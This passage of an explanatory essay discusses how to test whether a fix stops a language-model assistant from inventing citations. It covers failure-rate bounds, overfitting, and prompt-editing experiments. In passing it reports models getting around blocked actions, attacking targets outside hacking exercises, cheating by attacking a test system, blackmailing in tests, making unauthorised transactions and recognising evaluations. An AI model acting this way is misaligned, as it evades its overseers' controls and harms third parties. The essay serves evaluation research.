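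The assistant's developers can run a simple version of this check by instructing the unmodified assistant never to cite anything. This instruction serves the same purpose as Kali, the repair tool that can only delete functionality. If the assistant then passes every test, the test set cannot detect a fix that only removes citations. The developers should also check that the tests accept a reasonable alternative, such as an assistant that gives links instead of formatted references.

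### How much zero failures show

Suppose the new assistant invents a source on a share *p* of some kind of request. If its developers test it on *n* requests drawn at random from that kind, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*

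| Requests tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An assistant that invents a source almost one time in ten could still show zero failures on 30 fresh requests. Even after 300 requests without a failure, an assistant that handles 10,000 such requests a day could be inventing about 100 sources a day.

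The bound does not apply to the 30 exposing prompts, because the developers did not draw them at random and chose the fix for its success on them. The bound also assumes they tested only one fix. A fix that leaves a failure rate of 5 per cent has a 21 per cent chance of passing all 30 prompts in a fresh set. If the developers try ten such fixes, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one will pass all 30. They should therefore choose a fix first, then calculate the bound from prompts they have not used before.

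A run without failures may also be weak evidence that the fix worked. If the old assistant invented sources on 2 per cent of ordinary requests, it would have a 55 per cent chance of handling 30 of them without a failure. This is another reason to run the old version on the same prompts.

If the grader misses some failures, the bound has to rise. Suppose it misses invented sources as often as Canesse and colleagues' classifier missed refusals, about 14 per cent of the time. The bound for 30 requests is then 9.5 per cent divided by 0.86, or about 11 per cent.

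The bound covers only requests like the ones tested, and a small change in the situation can greatly change the result. OpenAI built two similar evaluations after training Astra. In one, a second model refused permission for an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. In the other, the computer system blocked an action, for example with an "access denied" error, and Astra looked for a way around the block in 19 per cent of runs. That was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 64 per cent, but nobody could have predicted the 19 per cent from the zero on the first evaluation.

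### Why a test loses value once a model has trained on its likeness

A test on a few hundred prompts is useful because a model's behaviour on them is usually similar to its behaviour elsewhere. An assistant that invents sources when answering the test prompts probably does so for other users too. Training on close copies of the test prompts can break this connection, because it can raise the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. A fix based on a wrong diagnosis is then more likely to pass, so by the earlier odds calculation, a pass is weaker evidence that the diagnosis was right.

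The wording fix makes the 30 exposing prompts, and every prompt that resembles them, weaker evidence that the assistant has stopped inventing sources. A good result on a reworded copy would have been some evidence of this before training, but afterwards it mainly shows that the training worked on that style of request. Fresh prompts are a better test than ten of the 30 set aside in advance, because zero failures on ten gives an upper bound of 26 per cent on the failure rate (at 95 per cent confidence), and all 30 come from the same batch of complaints.

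Anthropic's blackmail tests may provide a real example of overfitting. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios built like those tests. Anthropic then decided not to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 on a suite covering blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company explains that Haiku 4.5, like Sonnet 4.5, often said it was being tested. The suite consisted of many variants of three basic stories, and Anthropic did not trust it to represent real situations. Training on similar scenarios may have made the tests easier to recognise, but later models without that training also recognise tests, so it need not be the cause.

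Building a test after training, as OpenAI did, guarantees that the current model was not trained on it. That protection ends if the developers use the results to design training data for the next model.

### Testing an explanation by editing the prompt

A diagnosis of the assistant's failure could guide the choice of both fix and test prompts, and it can be tested before anyone builds a fix. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a system called CHIVE that does this automatically:

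1. CHIVE gives a model tens of thousands of prompts and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. That model proposes causes and tests them in 5 to 15 experiments. Each experiment edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A separate judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

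In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. Despite those names, the function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

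The same method would work for the citation assistant. Perhaps it invents sources because users ask for a fixed number of them. To find out, its developers could replace "give me five sources" with "give me any sources you know of" and collect 30 new responses. They could also add the demand for five sources to prompts that had not led to invented ones. If the first edit nearly eliminates invented sources and the second produces some, a sensible fix would teach the assistant that it may return fewer sources than the user asked for. If neither edit has much effect, training on requests for five sources would probably not fix the problem.

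Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by at most 15, and they leave out the cases in between. They also filter out edits that change several things at once, and behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason. In one story, the main character's name changed from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits to the prompt. The developers of the assistant would face both problems. Deleting the sentence that requires five sources also shortens the prompt, so they should also try deleting an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

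Such experiments identify a feature of the prompt that affects the behaviour, but not how the model computes its answer or what in its training caused the problem. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured results as established, because many of CHIVE's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They add in their summary that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, and that it is often difficult to design a clean edit for a more sophisticated one.

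There seems to be no easy substitute for running the experiments. Karvonen and colleagues asked a predicting model whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of three kinds of tool for reading the model's activations than it did from the conversation alone. A model trained on CHIVE's results about its own behaviour also predicted that behaviour no better than a different model trained on the same results. The assistant's own account of why it invented a source is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing.

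### Where the comparison with patches breaks down

A conventional program usually gives the same output for the same input, but a language model often does not. If each of the 30 exposing prompts produces an invented source half the time, the old assistant would fail on only about 15 of them in a second run, even without a fix. Canesse and colleagues avoided this problem by making their models always choose the most probable next token. Developers whose assistant does not work that way need to run each prompt several times on both the old and the new version.

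Repeated runs cannot replace new prompts, though. Running 30 prompts ten times each gives 300 results, but the 1 per cent bound requires 300 independently chosen requests. Suppose the assistant always fails on one request in ten and never on the others. The chance that 30 random requests include none that fail is 4 per cent, however many times the developers run them.

Language models also have no reference patch, since nobody will ever write down the correct weights for an assistant. Their developers are therefore in much the same position as a programmer working on an unfixed bug. They have a good partial oracle for invented citations, because they can usually check a catalogue to see whether an article exists, but they have no such catalogue for flattery or bad advice.

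People can read an instruction added to fix a language model, but they cannot tell from billions of changed weights that further training has special-cased 30 prompts. Methods that judge a patch from its code therefore have no close counterpart for fixes made by further training.

The effects of a code edit are also easier to confine than those of further training. A program's output normally stays the same on inputs that never run the changed lines, so a tester can concentrate on the inputs that do. Further training may change the weights that a model uses for every prompt. Nearby legitimate requests are still the best place to look for damage from the citation fix, but the developers also need to test the model on a broad set of unrelated tasks.

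Another difference is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Programs can also behave differently under test. The patched gzip, for example, stopped hanging only when a debugging option was on, but a tester can switch that option off. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence in either direction. OpenAI suggests treating evaluations in which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like evaluations it saw in training.

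Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's open-source software. When the instructions more explicitly prohibited internet use, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and the institute could not yet tell how much this explained the attacks.

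A model is less likely to recognise a test that replays real requests. In OpenAI's comparison on past tasks, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This check can detect awareness only if the models express it in their written reasoning. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although the effect on its behaviour had so far been modest. It is therefore better to test the citation assistant with real users' requests, including their typing errors, than with tidy questions that all ask for references.

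These differences make a language model fix harder to judge than a patch, but training can also fix more than its developers intended. A code edit that corrects one missing check leaves the same mistake elsewhere in the program, but Anthropic's training on advice to users reduced blackmail in situations that looked nothing like the training data. OpenAI reports a similar result from a test that gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems and a chance to cheat by attacking part of the test system. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55 per cent of runs at the maximum reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating in other tasks but had not built training exercises like this one. It cautions that the test involved only two planted targets, and in the institute's exercises Astra did not respect every boundary of this kind. Still, a language model fix that looks narrow may turn out to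 be broad, and only held-out tests can show which it is.

### Suppressing a known failure as a stopgap

These standards are arguably too demanding when a failure is already causing harm. If lawyers are putting the assistant's citations into court documents, an instruction never to cite anything is worth adding the same day. It removes a useful feature, but users can find sources elsewhere, and a client could lose a case because of an invented one. GenProg's developers made a similar argument for deleting functionality to close a severe vulnerability.

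Added instructions can be very effective. OpenAI tested its models in simulated offices with and without a policy listing the actions for which the model must ask permission. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. Astra had less room to improve, and its overall rate fell from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. Another possible stopgap is training directly on the failing cases, which Kutasov and colleagues accept for narrow problems.

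The objection is sound, but it applies more to some stopgaps than to others. Developers can remove an instruction and test the model without it, as OpenAI did. The effects of training on the prompts that exposed the fault are harder to remove, and the training makes those prompts less useful for judging later fixes. The citation assistant's developers would therefore do better to start with the instruction, keep their held-out prompts unused, and switch the instruction off when they test the lookup fix. Until then, they can truthfully tell users that the assistant no longer gives citations, but not that they have fixed its tendency to make them up.
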